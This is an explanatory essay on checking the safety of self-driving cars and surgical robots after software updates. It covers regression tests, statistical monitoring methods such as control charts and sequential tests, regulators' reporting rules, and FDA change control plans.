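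Regression tests support part of the argument that a safety claim still holds after an update. The developer runs the old and new versions on the same recorded situations and looks for cases that only the new one gets wrong. Suppose the two versions act differently in one situation out of 200. To show with 95% confidence that the update adds at most one failure per million situations, the developer has to replay about three million of them without finding a new failure. The versions will act differently in only about 15,000, so engineers can concentrate on those. Recorded road users can't react to the car's new behavior, so these cases need an interactive simulator, which has errors of its own.

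Engineers also need to trace which decisions depend on the part they changed. In Waymo's case, the features for keeping out of a bus's way were old, and the new predictions made them misfire. Tests of the prediction software alone could have missed this, because the new predictions might have been more accurate on average. The regression tests needed to include scenarios in which a school bus stays stopped long enough for the car to calculate that it is in the bus's way.

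Statisticians can also count evidence from the old software version at a reduced weight. In the simplest model, each old mile counts as a fixed fraction of a new one. If the fraction is one half, 300 million old miles without a death count as 150 million, and the new version needs 30 weeks of driving instead of 60. But somebody has to justify the fraction, and changing a single line of code can make a car much more dangerous.

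The developer's history of updates can be evidence that a new update made nothing worse. An assessor who is 97.5% sure of that, and 97.5% sure of the claim for the old version, can be at least 95% sure of the claim for the new one. The formula Littlewood and Strigini used gives 97.5% confidence that the next update will be harmless if all 38 previous updates were. Building that record would take eight years at one update every 11 weeks, and one harmful update among the 38 would lower the confidence to 95%. Few developers could rely on their history alone, so most also need the regression tests and the analysis of changes.

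### Checking the data every week

In-service monitoring means collecting and analysing data on incidents and performance after release. Because deaths are rare, it has to rely on leading indicators, which are events that are more common than the harm and tend to come before it. For a car these include hard braking, near misses and traffic violations, and for a surgical robot they include vetoes by the surgeon and unplanned stops. A leading indicator has to be checked periodically against actual harm, because a fall in vetoes, for example, could mean that the robot has improved or that surgeons have stopped paying attention.

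A control chart shows whether a weekly count has risen by more than chance would explain. If a fleet averages 16 traffic violations a week, the usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 16 + 3√16 = 28. A higher count triggers an investigation. If nothing has changed, the count exceeds the limit about once in nine years. But if an update raises the average to 20, the count takes 29 weeks, on average, to exceed it.

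A cumulative sum detects small increases sooner than the control chart does. Each week the analyst subtracts 18 from the number of violations and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero if it becomes negative. At an average of 16 violations a week the total keeps returning to zero, while at 20 it grows by about two a week. If the alarm is set to go off when the total reaches 20, it takes about ten weeks to detect the increase, and false alarms are about as rare as on the control chart.

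Ordinary significance tests raise too many false alarms when repeated every week. If an analyst runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate 50 times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three.

Sequential tests avoid this. To test whether the rate of harm has risen to r times its accepted level, the analyst calculates

M = rᵏ × e^(−(r − 1)E)

where k is the number of events so far and E is the number expected at the accepted rate. If the true rate is no higher than the accepted one, the chance that M ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the analyst checks. With r = 2, M reaches 48 if there are 20 events where ten were expected, so the alarm would already have sounded.

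The test can still be slow. If an update doubled the death rate of the fleet that drives 5 million miles a week, from an accepted 1.1 per 100 million miles, the test would take nearly three years to raise the alarm, after about 15 deaths. If injury crashes doubled from Waymo's past rate, it would take between two and three weeks. A fault that causes deaths without causing more injury crashes could therefore last through many versions, so investigators should examine every death individually rather than wait for the statistics.

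### What companies have to report

Each of the official reporting systems collects different events.

| System | What triggers a report | How soon | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash reporting order | A crash that meets set criteria | Within days for serious crashes | Violations without a crash; miles driven |
| UN rules for automated driving | "Critical occurrences", plus a yearly account of safety performance | Promptly for critical occurrences | Final guidance on thresholds |
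| FDA's adverse event rules | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one | Usually within 30 days for manufacturers | Number of operations; proof of cause |

Under the American order, NHTSA learns quickly of the events the order covers. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The cars that passed school buses hit nobody, so the order did not require a report, and NHTSA first heard of the problem from the media.

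The UN rules could cover more. Draft guidance from May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, contains reporting templates and defines thresholds for critical occurrences. If those thresholds exclude illegal manoeuvres that don't cause a collision, the reports would miss the next fault like Waymo's. The link between reports and repairs is also still under discussion. In April the European Commission proposed removing the word "expected" from an explanation of how monitoring leads to system updates, to avoid implying an obligation (GlobalAutoRegs).

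NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December 2025, is a good model for routine reporting. It asks how many stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered, which software version was running in each incident, and what remote assistants did. With the answers, anyone could divide incidents by encounters to get a failure rate, and use the software versions to see whether a repair lowered it. The equivalent for a surgical robot would be the number of times it performed each autonomous function, by software version, with the patients' outcomes after discharge. The FDA's database still lacks such a count of uses, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

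### Change control plans for surgical robots

A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before changing a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect safety. With a predetermined change control plan, it can get certain changes authorised in advance. The plan describes the changes, the tests each one must pass, and the possible effects on patients. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

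For the gallbladder robot, a plan might allow the software that locates the bile duct to be retrained on images from more hospitals, and require every new version to locate the duct to within a millimetre in 1,000 cases. Letting the robot cut without a surgeon's approval would be a different use of the device, so it shouldn't be in the plan.

The plan should require the manufacturer to compare each version with both the original and the previous version, because small losses can add up, as they can along a chain of 510(k) clearances. It should also require new test cases for each update, since the same 1,000 cases provide weaker evidence each time the developer reuses them.

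### Trading certainty at approval for monitoring

In its August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at approval if monitoring afterwards were stronger. The monitoring could include repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of the device's work, and watching for declining performance, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so nobody has tried this approach on one. The question also matters for robots like SRT-H, in which one network instructs another in ordinary language.

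Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA guidance from before generative AI allowed data collected after release to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

Supporters of accepting less evidence before approval in exchange for monitoring afterward can argue that trials before approval are too small to detect slight differences in rare harms, which show up only in routine use. Monitoring also covers later software versions and unusual patients that the trial did not include. Where no surgeon is available, a longer trial leaves patients without an operation.

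The main objection is that patients bear the uncertainty while the data come in. Suppose the FDA approves a robot that should injure the bile duct in at most 0.3% of operations but does so in 1%. If every injury is reported immediately, the sequential test with r = 10/3 raises the alarm after about 600 operations. By then the robot has caused about six injuries, compared with about two at the accepted rate. That may be tolerable if the robot offers a large benefit. But if only half the injuries are reported, there is at least a 50% chance that the alarm never sounds, however many patients the robot operates on. Reporting of only half is a realistic assumption, since surgeons in the Czech register missed more than half of the major injuries during the operation.

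One practical objection, which Lenz notes, is that the FDA may need new legal powers for some of the monitoring the paper describes. Another is that a hospital that has bought a robot and trained its staff will be reluctant to stop using it over an ambiguous signal. Although Waymo owned every car in its recall, could update them all within two weeks and had detailed recordings of what they did, NHTSA was still asking a year later whether the fix had worked. A surgical robot maker that relies on hospitals to follow up patients would know less than Waymo did.

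The trade is reasonable for functions whose errors are frequent, visible and reversible, such as moving a camera. It is much harder to justify for cutting a duct or an artery, because the injuries are rare and often appear only after the patient has gone home. If the FDA does allow it for these cuts, the patient registry should be running before the first sale, and approval should cover a fixed number of operations. The manufacturer would then need complete follow-up data to continue, because missing reports could make the robot look safer than it is.
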